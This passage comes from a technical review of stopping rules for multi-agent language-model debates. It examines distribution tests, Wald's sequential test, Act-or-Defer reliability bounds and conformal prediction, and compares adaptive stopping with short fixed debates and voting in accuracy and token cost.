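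The fitted mixture gives a cumulative curve, F(ψ), which is the share of questions on which a judge's chance of being right is at most ψ. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves for successive rounds:

D(t) = maximum over ψ of |F(ψ) in round t − F(ψ) in round t − 1|

Suppose 40% of the questions have a ψ of at most 0.5 after one round and 37% do after the next. If the gap is no larger at any other value of ψ, D is 0.03. The debate ends when D has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, so that a temporary lull doesn't end it too early. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeAnything, D fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and stayed low only from round 6.

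### What the test saved

Hu and colleagues tried four models on each text set and three on each set with images. The table gives the range across models.

| Question set | Stopping round | Change in accuracy compared with ten rounds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench (sport) | 4 to 7 | −1.03 to −0.20 |
| JudgeBench | 5 to 6 | −0.33 to −0.16 |
| LLMBar | 5 to 6 | −0.67 to −0.08 |
| TruthfulQA | 5 to 6 | −0.62 to −0.13 |
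| MLLM-Judge | 4 to 5 | −0.62 to 0 |
| JudgeAnything | 2 to 8 | 0 |

Across the 22 combinations of model and question set, the debates stopped after an average of 5.1 rounds instead of ten and lost 0.34 points of accuracy. If a right answer is worth 300,000 tokens, the value used earlier, that loss is equivalent to about 1,000 tokens per question. On JudgeBench, where a question averages 1,147 tokens and a verdict 174, one extra round for seven judges uses nearly 18,000 tokens. Stopping early is clearly better than always running ten rounds.

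But few designers would run ten rounds. Hu and colleagues also tested a fixed three-round debate with Gemini, and it came within 0.03 to 0.61 points of the adaptive version on all six sets. They say the adaptive version used fewer rounds on average, but their table lists between four and eight rounds for it.

The choice of threshold made little difference to accuracy. For Gemini on JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.20 stopped the debate after four rounds and 0.02 stopped it after eight, while at 0.01 it ran to the limit. Accuracy was 67.6% after three rounds, 67.7% after six and 68.1% after ten, a spread of about three of the 620 questions.

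A more basic limitation is that counting correct verdicts requires having the right answers already. D also compares whole sets of questions, so the test gives one stopping round per set and model, not one per question. In practice, the test uses labelled examples to choose the length of a fixed-round debate.

Hu's procedure has a separate rule that ends a debate as soon as all seven judges agree. This rule works on individual questions and needs no labels. By round 2, the judges were typically either all right or all wrong. If the two rules run together, unanimity will end most debates before the statistical test stops the rest, so the test will save much less than the table suggests.

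D can also miss changes in the judges' answers. If every judge switches from right to wrong on ten questions and from wrong to right on another ten, the distribution stays the same and D is zero.

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that debate is more accurate than a majority vote among the first verdicts, provided at least one judge starts from a correct reading of the question. In their experiments, however, the vote did better in 6 of the 22 combinations, by as much as 7.8 points. The proof assumes that the vote's accuracy differs from the average judge's only by an error that shrinks as the panel grows. But a vote among independent judges that are usually right is more accurate than the average judge, as in the earlier example of five voters, and a larger panel widens the gap.

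### A settled debate can still be wrong

Once answers have settled, more argument of the same kind adds very little. In Hu's results, accuracy was higher after ten rounds than at the stopping round in 18 of the 22 combinations and lower in none, but the gains were far too small to justify the extra tokens. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a panel of seven judges assessed whether computer programs were correct. The judges changed 11.8% of their verdicts in the first exchange, 0.7% in the second and 0.1% in the third.

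A debate can settle on a wrong answer even when one of the debaters had found the right one. *The Cost of Consensus* reports that at least one member of a team of Ministral-3-8B models independently found the right answer to 53.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems, but the teams' final answers were right only 20.7% of the time. The teams could have done much better, though probably not by adding more rounds of the same debate.

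In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how often models' unanimous answers are wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B held four-round debates on questions from eight subjects in the MMLU-Pro exam. Of the questions they initially disagreed on, 23.9% ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. In the worst subject, a system that always acted on the unanimous answer was wrong 32.1% of the time.

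Hu's test counts correct verdicts, so Wang, Xie and colleagues are not quite accurate when they object that it detects agreement but not whether the agreement is correct. But the test doesn't require the verdicts to be correct for the debate to stop. If the judges are unanimously wrong on a third of the questions and nothing changes, D is zero and the debate ends.

Agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct, partly because groups usually settle on the answer most members started with. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) examined groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of these groups settled on the initial majority's answer, and this was also the most common way they became unanimously wrong. By round 12, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the models reflected on their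 answers instead of debating.

The debaters' attitudes to one another also affect whether they agree on a wrong answer. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), describing the relations between debaters as friendlier raised the share of disputed questions that ended in a wrong consensus from 11.2% to 32.0%. A unanimity rule would have stopped all those debates as if they had succeeded. Lowering contentiousness during a debate, as MACI does, could also make wrong consensus more common.

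Settling also removes disagreement, which is a useful warning of error. Before the judges in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* saw one another's opinions, their majority was right on 65.3% of the programs that split them four to three and on 85.5% of the rest. Among the programs followed through every round, there was dissent on two thirds of the panel's initial errors. After three exchanges, every wrong decision was unanimous. The size of the effect is uncertain for hard cases because the experiment dropped any program that received an unreadable reply from a judge, and most of those programs were disputed.

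The earlier rounds preserve some of this information. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which covers medical questions, points out that when a debate stops at unanimity, final agreement is 100% by definition and can't distinguish good answers from bad ones. It proposes recording how strongly the debaters agreed in round 1, how often the majority changed, and whether one minority answer kept a supporter throughout. In the invented debate, first-round agreement was only 60%, and the answer 12 kept a supporter in all four rounds. Both are reasons to doubt the majority answer, 15, even though the majority never changed.

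*Unanimously Wrong* also tracks how many of the documents retrieved in each round are repeats. A rising share suggests that the search has run out of new evidence. Compared with unchanged answers, this is a more direct sign that further rounds won't help, but it only works for debaters that look things up.

### Deadlock looks stable

A deadlock can pass the same tests as an agreement. If five debaters are split three to two and nobody switches, the majority answer stays the same and U is 0.21, well below 1/3. Even a split of two, two and one gives a U of 0.33, just under the threshold.

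Wang, Li and colleagues used eight debaters. If they split evenly and none of them switches answers, U is only 0.17. There is no majority, so the program has to break the tie. If it always breaks ties the same way, the "majority" never changes, and the debate ends with an answer that half the group rejects.

Stopping a deadlocked debate is reasonable because the debaters are no longer changing their answers, but treating the result as settled is a mistake. Liu and colleagues avoid this by passing deadlocked questions to more agents. A program that uses the entropy rule could similarly check the size of the majority when it stops and, if the majority is small, ask a judge to decide.

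### The price of two quiet rounds

A rule that needs two quiet rounds always uses tokens on rounds that, by its own measure, changed little. It can't stop before round 3, because round 1 has no earlier round to compare with. If all five debaters in the example had given the same answer in round 1, a unanimity check would have stopped the debate after 3,500 tokens, while the majority and entropy rules would have used 35,500. Adding a unanimity check to either rule would avoid these extra rounds, but the debate would also end on any mistake that all five shared.

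When the debaters disagree, the two rounds of waiting use 32,000 tokens. If a right answer is worth 300,000 tokens, those rounds are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by more than 10.7 points. Requiring one quiet round instead of two lowers the threshold to 5.3 points, but makes it more likely that a temporary lull ends the debate. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) replaces the count of quiet rounds with a statistical test with chosen error rates.

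The waiting period also limits how many tokens these rules can save compared with a short debate. Neither rule can stop a debate before the end of the third round, so neither can use fewer tokens than the same debate fixed at three rounds, as Wang, Li and colleagues confirmed.

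## Stopping on a statistical test

The majority and entropy rules count quiet rounds, so a round that barely qualifies counts as much as one in which nothing changes. A sequential test instead adds up the strength of the evidence and stops once the total is large enough. Abraham Wald developed the best-known one in the 1940s for quality control, where an inspector wants to accept or reject a batch after checking as few items as possible. Andrea Morandi's *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* uses Wald's test to decide when to end a debate. Another method, Act-or-Defer, estimates how likely the current answer is to be right and hands the question to a person if that chance stays too low.

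### Wald's test applied to a debate

After each round, a judge reads the debaters' latest answers and gives them a consensus score s between 0 and 1. There are two possible explanations for the scores. If the debaters have converged, the scores follow a distribution f₁, which favours high values. If they haven't, the scores follow f₀, which favours low ones. Each score adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running total:

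Λ = log(f₁(s₁)/f₀(s₁)) + log(f₁(s₂)/f₀(s₂)) + …

A score that is twice as likely under convergence as without it adds log 2, or about 0.69, to Λ, and one that is half as likely subtracts the same amount. The debate ends with a verdict of "consensus" if Λ reaches an upper boundary and "no consensus" if it reaches a lower one. Otherwise it continues, up to a cap that Morandi sets at eight rounds.

The designer chooses how often the test may declare a consensus that doesn't exist (the false-consensus rate) and how often it may miss a real one (the missed-consensus rate). These determine the boundaries:

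- upper boundary = log((1 − missed-consensus rate) / false-consensus rate)
- lower boundary = log(missed-consensus rate / (1 − false-consensus rate))

With both rates at 5%, the boundaries are log 19 and −log 19, or 2.94 and −2.94.

Every sequence of scores that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as likely if the debaters have converged as if they haven't. The probabilities of these sequences add up to at most 1 if the debaters have converged, so they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, if they haven't. The same argument limits the chance of missed consensus to 5.3%. Morandi gives both limits as 5%, which is slightly too strict, but Wald's boundaries do keep the sum of the two error rates at or below 10%. These limits all assume that the designer knows f₀ and f₁ and that each score is an independent draw from one of them.

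### A worked example

Morandi models the scores with Beta distributions, a flexible family for quantities between 0 and 1. In his main simulation, f₀ is Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, and f₁ is Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. A score of s then adds

2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s) − 0.577

| Consensus score | Added to the total |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 |
| 0.52 | about 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 2.86 |
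| 0.78 | 3.34 |
| 0.85 | 4.71 |

Suppose the judge gives 0.60 in round 1 and 0.75 in round 2. The total is 0.90 after round 1, so the debate continues. It rises to 3.76 after round 2, which is above 2.94, so the debate stops with a verdict of consensus. Neither score would have been enough alone, because a score has to reach about 0.76 to end the debate in one round.

(Morandi prints 3.50 for a score of 0.78 and puts the neutral score at 0.55. His formula gives 3.34 and 0.52. Neither slip changes when his examples stop.)

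Low scores also end the debate. A score of 0.20 in round 1 takes the total past −2.94, and the program returns "no consensus". But Morandi describes non-convergence as the case in which another round is justified, so the rule stops the debate when the test most strongly supports continuing it. He suggests passing such questions to a stronger model or a person, which makes sense if early disagreement predicts lasting disagreement, but often it doesn't. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, most of the judges' initial disagreements disappeared in the first exchange.

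### The simulated results

With these two distributions, a score adds 1.99 on average when the debaters have converged. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀, and it measures how easily the test can tell them apart. Wald's approximation divides the average distance to be covered by this figure:

expected rounds ≈ (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) / 1.99 = 1.33

In Morandi's simulation, which drew 50,000 sequences of scores for each hypothesis, converged debates took 2.34 rounds on average. The approximation underestimates this because it assumes the total stops exactly at the boundary, while the last score usually carries it well past. Averaged over both hypotheses, the test took 2.38 rounds and gave the correct verdict 98.3% of the time. When Morandi made the distributions harder to tell apart, with a divergence of 0.70, the test took an average of 4.68 rounds, and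 14% of the debates reached the cap.

These figures show how the test behaves if the distributions are right, but they aren't evidence that the test shortens real debates. Morandi searched for distributions that would produce the average number of rounds he had planned for, so the saving of about half the rounds, compared with a fixed five, is an input to the simulation.

The simulation also compares Wald's test with a simple stability rule, which stops when two successive scores differ by 0.05 or less. The stability rule took 5.14 rounds and was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Morandi concludes that his test "strictly dominates" it.

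But the simulation's design made this result almost inevitable. Each simulated debate has either converged from the start or never converges, and its scores are drawn independently from the same distribution in every round. The scores therefore have no trend, and two similar scores in a row are a coincidence that carries almost no information about which distribution they came from. In a real debate, the scores should rise as the debaters move towards one another and level off when they stop, which is the change a stability rule is meant to detect.

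Morandi tests scores that are correlated from one round to the next. At a correlation of 0.6, the error rates rise from under 2% to about 7%. But these scores fluctuate around a constant average, so they don't represent a debate that starts in disagreement and ends in agreement. In such a debate, Wald's test also reaches its verdict late, because low scores from the early rounds stay in the total after the debaters have converged.

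### The test with real models

Morandi then ran real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge, so it scored sets of answers that included its own. He used 200 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and dropped the few debates whose answers the program couldn't evaluate. The table gives accuracy, the number of wrong answers it implies, and model calls per question.

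| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Calls | MMLU accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote after one round | 99.0 | 2 of 200 | 3 | 94.4 | 11 of 198 | 3 |
| Five-round debate | 99.0 | 2 of 199 | 15 | 93.8 | 12 of 195 | 15 |
| Sequential test | 97.0 | 6 of 200 | 4.06 | 94.2 | 11 of 191 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the sequential test stopped 98% of the debates with a consensus verdict, nearly always after round 1, before the debaters had read one another's answers. That round takes four calls, three for the answers and one for the judge's score. The five-round debate used 3.7 times as many calls as the test, but the test used a third more than the vote.

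Both differences are larger when measured in tokens. In the running example, the vote uses 2,100 tokens, and a judge that reads the question and the three answers adds 1,700, for a total of 3,800. Five rounds of debate with last-round reading use 28,500. The sequential test therefore uses about an eighth as many tokens as the five-round debate and nearly twice as many as the vote.

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant. At around 95% accuracy with 200 questions per method, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two methods is about 4.4 percentage points. The largest gap in the table, between 99.0% and 97.0% on GSM8K, is a difference of four questions, or 1.4 standard errors.

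There is also little reason to expect a real difference between the vote and the sequential test on GSM8K. Both almost always returned the majority answer among three independent answers from the same three models. The 2-point gap mostly reflects how much the models' answers vary from one run to the next.

### Why the test never stopped on MMLU

On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates reached the eight-round cap. In the running example, eight rounds and eight scores from the judge would use 61,900 tokens, 29 times as many as the vote, which was just as accurate.

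The cause is the calibration. For each set of questions, Morandi ran 40 separate debates to the cap, then fitted f₁ to the scores of debates that ended with the right answer and f₀ to the scores of those that ended with a wrong one. On MMLU, the average score was 0.93 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. Three strong models that choose the same option look equally united whether or not it is correct, so the judge's score can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

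With the fitted distributions, any score above 0.8 adds between −0.30 and +0.07 to the total. Eight such scores can't raise the total above 0.6 or lower it below −2.4, so a debate with scores in that range couldn't reach either boundary. The outcome was settled before the first test question, although Morandi writes that the total wanders randomly until it hits the cap. Anyone who adopts the method can do the same calculation after calibration and use a fixed number of rounds if the total can't reach the boundaries.

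Morandi considers the calibration's ability to give this warning his main result, and it is useful. But an uninformative signal gives no reason to stop or to continue, so the choice should depend on what another round is likely to add. The scores' lack of information on MMLU therefore doesn't support his claim that continuing was right there. Five rounds did no better than one on these questions, so stopping by default after the first would have saved computation with no worse results.

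### How little the calibration rests on

The GSM8K calibration appeared to separate right answers from wrong ones very well, but it was fitted on almost no wrong answers. At 99% accuracy, 40 debates would contain an average of 0.4 wrong answers. The fitted f₀, Beta(13.21, 21.25), has a narrow peak around 0.38, which one or two debates scored repeatedly over eight rounds might produce.

The fitted f₁, Beta(0.55, 0.10), is spread so widely that it gives very low scores a higher probability than the narrow f₀ does. A score above 0.67 therefore stops the debate with a verdict of consensus, but so does a score below about 0.13, when the debaters hardly agree on anything. Only scores between roughly 0.33 and 0.42 lead to an immediate verdict of "no consensus". Morandi rejected a more flexible family of distributions because the evidence for consensus would not always rise with the score, but his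 own fitted pair has the same defect. This defect probably did little harm on GSM8K, where the debaters nearly always agreed.

His measure of separation is also wrong for this pair. He reports a divergence of 9.80, but the published parameters give about 171, because f₀ makes a perfect score almost impossible. In one example, a single score of 1.00 adds 266.7 to the total, 90 times the amount required to stop the test. On GSM8K, the sequential test therefore accumulated hardly any evidence and worked as a simple cut-off on the first score.

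Calibration also takes 1,280 calls, counting the judge's, to run 40 debates for eight rounds each. The test saves about 11 calls per GSM8K question compared with five-round debates, so it makes up for the calibration calls after 117 questions. It never makes up for them compared with a vote, because it saves no calls there.

### Acting only on a reliable answer

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach. Its program looks up how often the debaters were right in similar past debates, and acts on the current answer only if that record is good enough. Otherwise the debate continues. If the answer still isn't reliable enough after four rounds, the program defers by passing the question to a person.

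Two numbers describe the state of a debate after each round. The debaters assign probabilities to the possible answers, and the program averages them. The first number is the probability of the leading answer, and the second is its lead over the runner-up. (An appendix defines the first number as the share of debaters who chose the answer. With three debaters, that could take only three values, and a cut-off of 0.90 would mean unanimity. In the results, such a cut-off acts on far fewer questions than a unanimity rule, so the program evidently used stated probabilities.)

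The program then finds the k past debates whose numbers were closest in the same round, with k equal to 128, 256 or 512. For each k, it calculates

lower bound = share of those debates that were right − bias correction − √(log(12/0.03) / (2k))

and uses the highest of the three results.

The bias correction accounts for differences between similar debates. The program uses a fifth of the past debates to estimate how reliability varies with the two numbers, then subtracts the largest change it finds over the distance to the furthest neighbour. The last term accounts for chance in a limited sample, and is 0.153 for 128 debates, 0.108 for 256 and 0.076 for 512. The 12 in the formula is the number of bounds the program calculates for each question (three values of k in each of four rounds), and 0.03 is the total chance that any of them is too high.

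Suppose 98% of the 512 most similar past debates were right, and the bias correction is 0.03. The lower bound is 0.98 − 0.03 − 0.076, or about 0.87. Among the 128 most similar, 99% were right and the correction is only 0.01, but the bound is lower, at 0.83, because the sample is smaller. The program uses the higher bound, 0.87.

Whether it acts depends on the user's budget, which is the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the program acts and is wrong. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts:

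budget = δ + α + ε

Here δ is the chance that a lower bound is too high (0.03), ε is an allowance for what the two numbers leave out about the debate (0.02), and α is the rest of the budget. The program acts when the lower bound is at least 1 − α. With a budget of 0.20, α is 0.15 and the threshold is 0.85, so the program in the example would act on the answer. With a budget of 0.15, the threshold is 0.90 and the debate would continue.

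### The limit on wrong actions and its assumptions

The proof that wrong actions stay within the budget follows this division. All 12 bounds hold at once with probability at least 97%. When they do, an answer that passes the threshold comes from a state where debaters are right at least 1 − α of the time. Taking the whole debate into account could lower that rate by at most ε, so the chance of a wrong action is at most α + ε. Adding δ for the cases where a bound fails gives the budget.

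This argument needs the past questions to come from the same source as the new ones, and the two numbers to depend only on the debate so far. It also needs the bias correction to be large enough, and the two numbers not to overstate an answer's reliability by more than ε. These last two conditions are harder to establish, and any probability that either fails is added to the limit.

Wang and colleagues check both conditions and say that their checks can only expose a bad failure, but even that overstates what the checks can do. To test the bias correction, they doubled it, and the program acted on only 1 to 3 percentage points fewer questions. This shows that the results aren't very sensitive to the correction, but it doesn't confirm that the correction is large enough, although they say it does.

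To test ε, Wang and colleagues added two more numbers to the description of each debate and found that predicted reliability hardly changed. But one was the runner-up's probability, which is the leader's probability minus its lead, and the other was entropy, which they call redundant for most questions. The check was therefore unlikely to detect anything that the first two numbers don't capture, such as a weak argument that all the debaters accepted.

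The limit also applies to wrong actions as a share of all questions. The error rate among the questions that the program acts on can be higher, up to

α + ε + δ / (share of questions acted on)

With a budget of 0.15 on the MMLU-Pro exam, the program acted on 29.8% of questions. At that share, the formula allows an error rate of up to 22% among those questions, but the actual rate was 2%.

### Results with generous budgets

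In the main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debated questions from six sets, including LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Half of the questions in each set supplied the past debates, and the other half were the test questions.

| Question set | Wrong if always answering after round 4 (%) | Budget (%) | Questions acted on (%) | Accuracy when acting (%) | Average rounds |
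|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8 | 33 | 84.4 | 96.4 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5 | 22 | 75.5 | 97.1 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 16 | 38 | 71.1 | 93.9 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 28 | 77 | 53.3 | 82.5 | 3.1 |
| LogiQA | 24 | 31 | 27.9 | 88.9 | 3.5 |
| MuSR | 34 | 76 | 9.0 | 70.3 | 3.8 |

Every budget in the table exceeds the error rate of a program that answers every question. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a user who tolerates wrong actions on 38% of questions needs no safeguard against a 16% error rate. Wang and colleagues say the budgets for GPQA and MuSR are too large for practical use, but the same objection applies to the other four.

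They emphasise that the program used only 9% to 12% of its budget on four of the sets. This was largely because of how they chose each budget. They tried up to 20 multiples of the error rate on the training questions and kept the one that let the program act most often while using no more than 10% of the budget.

Results for fixed budgets are more useful. At 10%, the program deferred on every question in the four sets reported. It had to, because even a perfect record among 512 similar debates gives a lower bound of at most 0.924. The program therefore never acts on a budget below about 12.7%, however easy the questions are. At 15%, it acted on 29.8% of MMLU-Pro questions with 98.0% accuracy and on 74.9% of BIG-Bench Hard questions with 98.5% accuracy, but on none in the other four sets. Among the fixed budgets tested on all six sets (15%, 20% and 30%), the program acted on a budget below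 the error rate of always answering in only one case, MMLU-Pro at 15%, where the budget was lower by less than a percentage point.

A simple cut-off works just as well if a designer tunes it to act on the same number of questions. On MMLU-Pro, acting whenever the leading answer's probability exceeded a tuned threshold gave 93.8% accuracy, compared with 93.9% for Act-or-Defer. Across four sets and two kinds of tuned rule, Act-or-Defer's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points above the tuned rule's to 1.6 points below it. Wang and colleagues accept this, but claim that their method has the advantage of letting a user state a budget in advance without searching for a threshold. However, they chose their own budgets by searching on labelled questions.

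Averages also hide weak subjects. When each subject in MMLU-Pro had its own budget, the budget for law came to 80%. The program then acted on 74% of the law questions and was right on 73% of those.

### Rounds saved by acting early

On MMLU-Pro, the program with the 38% budget stopped after 2.2 rounds on average. A version that could act only after round 4 was about as accurate when it acted (94.4% versus 93.9%) and acted on nearly as many questions. In the running example, 2.2 rounds use about 10,000 tokens and four rounds use 21,900, so acting early would save more than half the tokens.

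If each deferred question counts as four rounds, the questions that the program acted on took about 1.5 rounds on average, so at least half of them must have stopped after the independent answers. Much of the saving therefore comes from skipping debate, as in the systems that select which questions to debate.

With the 15% budget, the average rises to 3.5 rounds, and the saving in the example shrinks to 3,300 tokens per question. Running the 4,156 past debates used in this test would take 91 million tokens, so the method would have to run on about 27,600 new questions to save that many. It wouldn't work with far fewer past debates, because reducing them from 5,319 to 1,329 in one test left almost no questions that it could act on.

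Act-or-Defer also runs the most rounds on the questions where they help least, because it tests whether the current answer is reliable, not whether another round would improve it. On LogiQA, it ran all four rounds on 72% of the questions and then deferred them to a person anyway. A program that could predict when a debate would fail to produce a reliable answer would have deferred those questions after round 1.

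### Reading the signal correctly and answering correctly

The 5% error rates in Wald's test apply to conclusions about the scores, not to the debaters' answers. Suppose debaters converge on an answer to each of 1,000 questions, and 850 of those answers are right. A test calibrated to detect convergence could detect it correctly every time, within its stated error rates, and still return 150 wrong answers.

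Morandi's test with real models comes closer to a guarantee about answers, because he fitted the distributions to debates with right and wrong answers. If new scores follow those distributions, the 5% limit applies to how often a wrong debate passes as useful. The scores on GSM8K probably did not follow them. The test gave a verdict of useful consensus on all but four of the 200 questions, so at least two of the six wrong answers, or a third, passed as useful. This comparison is rough, because there were only six errors and he classified the calibration debates by their answers after eight rounds, but it does not support the 5% figure.

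Act-or-Defer limits wrong answers directly. In the example, a 15% budget allows up to 150 wrong actions in 1,000 questions, a limit the debaters would meet even if they answered every question. The guarantee is useful only if the budget is below the debaters' ordinary error rate and the assumptions about similar debates hold.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang et al.) offers a guarantee with fewer assumptions, but only for a debate of fixed length. Its method, conformal prediction, returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. The cut-off for entering the set comes from questions with known answers, using the average probability that the debaters gave to each right answer at the end of a chosen round. With 99 such questions and a 95% target for including the right answer, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest of these probabilities. For a new question, the set contains every answer at or above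 the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.20 and the debaters give 55% to A, 30% to B and 15% to C, the set is A and B, and the question goes to a person. If only one answer reaches the cut-off, the program acts on it.

The set contains the right answer at least 95% of the time if the new questions come from the same source as the old ones. This guarantee doesn't apply to any single question. Across questions, the program acts on a wrong answer at most 5% of the time, because it can do so only when the right answer is missing from the set. A user who needs a 5% limit can have one after a fixed round, while Act-or-Defer can't go below 12.7%.

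The sets also catch many false agreements. In 81.9% of the 586 cases where the debaters ended up unanimously wrong, the set at the 95% target contained either no answer or more than one. As with Act-or-Defer, simple cut-offs on probability or entropy caught about as many.

The guarantee no longer applies if the program stops at the first round in which the set shrinks to one answer. The right answer may be missing on a different 5% of questions in each round, so a program that can stop in any of four rounds could be wrong on up to 20%. Wang and colleagues say this and claim no coverage for early stopping. One remedy is to divide the 5% equally among the four rounds, allowing 1.25% in each. The 5% limit would then hold whenever the program stopped, without any assumption about similar debates. This would require at least 79 questions with known answers instead of 19, and the lower cut-off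 would leave more answers in each set, so more questions would go to a person.

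## Whether adaptive control beats a short fixed debate

Most of the savings claimed for adaptive control come from comparisons with long debates. Adaptive stopping has so far shown no clear gain in accuracy over a debate that always ends after two or three rounds, and it often uses more tokens. Adaptive designs do better when they skip debate on some questions or improve how the final answer is chosen.

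### What a fair comparison has to count

An adaptive debate should beat the best simple alternative that uses the same number of tokens, such as a vote among independent answers or a fixed debate of two or three rounds. If it beats only a fixed debate of five or ten rounds, a lower round limit might have produced the same gain.

The token count has to include everything the models read and every call to a moderator or judge. In the running example, an exchange among three debaters uses 6,600 tokens. A judge that reads the question and all three answers after each round, as in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adds 1,700 tokens, about a quarter more.

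Comparing a debate with a vote among the same number of answers overlooks much of the computation the debate uses. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small open models on four sets of 100 questions. Three debaters over three rounds averaged 84.4%, a vote among nine answers from the same model averaged 84.8%, and a single answer averaged 80.4%. The debate and the vote generated almost the same number of tokens, but the debate used 3.4 times as many when rereading is included, enough for a vote among about 30 answers.

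A shared token limit doesn't guarantee equal use either. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* capped each method at 960 generated tokens per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the median debate generated 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while the median vote generated only 26 to 117.

Some commercial models also make it hard to control how much they reason. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models and debates given the same budget of reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, another set of questions that combine several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% alone and 64.9% in a debate with a budget of 100 tokens, and 60.0% and 66.0% with 500. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call tends to show much less reasoning than its budget allows, while several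 calls show more under the same total budget. Part of the debate's lead may therefore come from extra reasoning. With Qwen3-30B, an open model, debate scored higher than the single model at 100 tokens but lower at 500 (20.6% for debate, 24.0% for the single model).

Technical faults can also hurt debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that long transcripts sometimes exceeded their servers' text limit. Debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points before they fixed this and was about level with it afterwards.

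The voting baseline should also be allowed to vary its number of samples. A program can request three answers and ask for more only if they differ, and Ferreira and colleagues cite several published rules that reduce the number of samples this way without losing accuracy. Another useful baseline is to have each model revise its answer alone. In *The Cost of Consensus*, ten debaters over three rounds used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as ten models revising alone, and they were no more accurate.

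*Think More or Read More?* makes the strictest comparison, with reading and reasoning sharing one limit, the context window. Across 980 combinations of model, question set, window and group size, the vote matched or beat debate in 93%. The vote was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. The vote led by 42 points in accuracy with windows of 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point at 6,000. A large window therefore removes most of debate's disadvantage, but the debaters still have to read the extra text.

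### Three rounds against fourteen

Wang and colleagues report the most direct test of adaptive stopping in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini first answer independently. In each later round, every copy reads the answers of two randomly chosen peers and revises its own. The researchers compare a 14-round debate with one that always stops after round 3 and with debates stopped by the majority and entropy rules described earlier. They use five question sets and count tokens read as well as generated.

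| When the debate stops | Average accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | GPQA-Diamond accuracy (%) | GPQA-Diamond tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 14 rounds | 76.87 | 57,400 | 42.00 | 85,000 |
| After 3 rounds | 77.33 | 12,400 | 43.33 | 19,200 |
| When the majority is stable | 76.13 | 13,800 | 43.33 | 23,600 |
| When entropy and switching are low | 77.20 | 18,600 | 44.00 | 38,300 |

The fixed three-round debate used 78% fewer tokens than the 14-round debate. Compared with the three-round debate, the majority rule used 12% more tokens and the entropy rule used 50% more.

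The accuracy differences are too small to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but most of the scores and standard deviations are what three runs of 50 questions would produce. If so, three rounds beat 14 by about one question in 250. In a separate set of debates, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after three rounds was 48.67%, compared with 43.33% in the table.

The adaptive rules can't stop earlier than the fixed stop, so they can beat it only by extending debate on questions where later rounds help. The entropy rule could detect that debaters disagreed, but not whether more argument would help. It did extend debates more on harder sets, using about twice as many tokens as the fixed stop on GPQA-Diamond and only 5% more on ScienceQA, an easier set of school science questions. But the extra 19,000 tokens per GPQA question came with a gain of only 0.67 points, which is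 worth about 2,000 tokens if a right answer is worth 300,000. On MMLU-Pro, the rule used 6,600 more tokens than the fixed stop and scored 2.7 points lower.

Even three rounds may be too many. When Wang and colleagues cut the 14-round debates at different points, average accuracy was near its peak from round 2 to round 5, with no significant difference between round 3 and its neighbours. They don't report a vote among the eight independent answers. Judging from token use in the other rounds, those answers took about 4,000 tokens, so a vote would have used about a third as many tokens as the three-round debate.

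Changing who reads whom had little effect. The study tested random peers, fixed neighbours, several rules for switching between patterns, and a learned network. Over 14 rounds, each averaged between 75.7% and 77.1% and used about 57,000 tokens. Combining the entropy rule with a program that chose the reading pattern gave 76.8% with 18,800 tokens, no better than the fixed stop.

Wang and colleagues also cut off 14-round debates between other models at round 3. Each cell gives the accuracy in percent after 14 rounds, then after 3.

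| Model | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.3 / 92.7 | 90.0 / 90.0 | 42.0 / 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7 / 94.0 | 94.0 / 94.7 | 66.0 / 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 / 94.7 | 96.0 / 91.3 | 62.7 / 60.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.7 / 88.0 | 98.7 / 99.3 | 54.7 / 58.7 |

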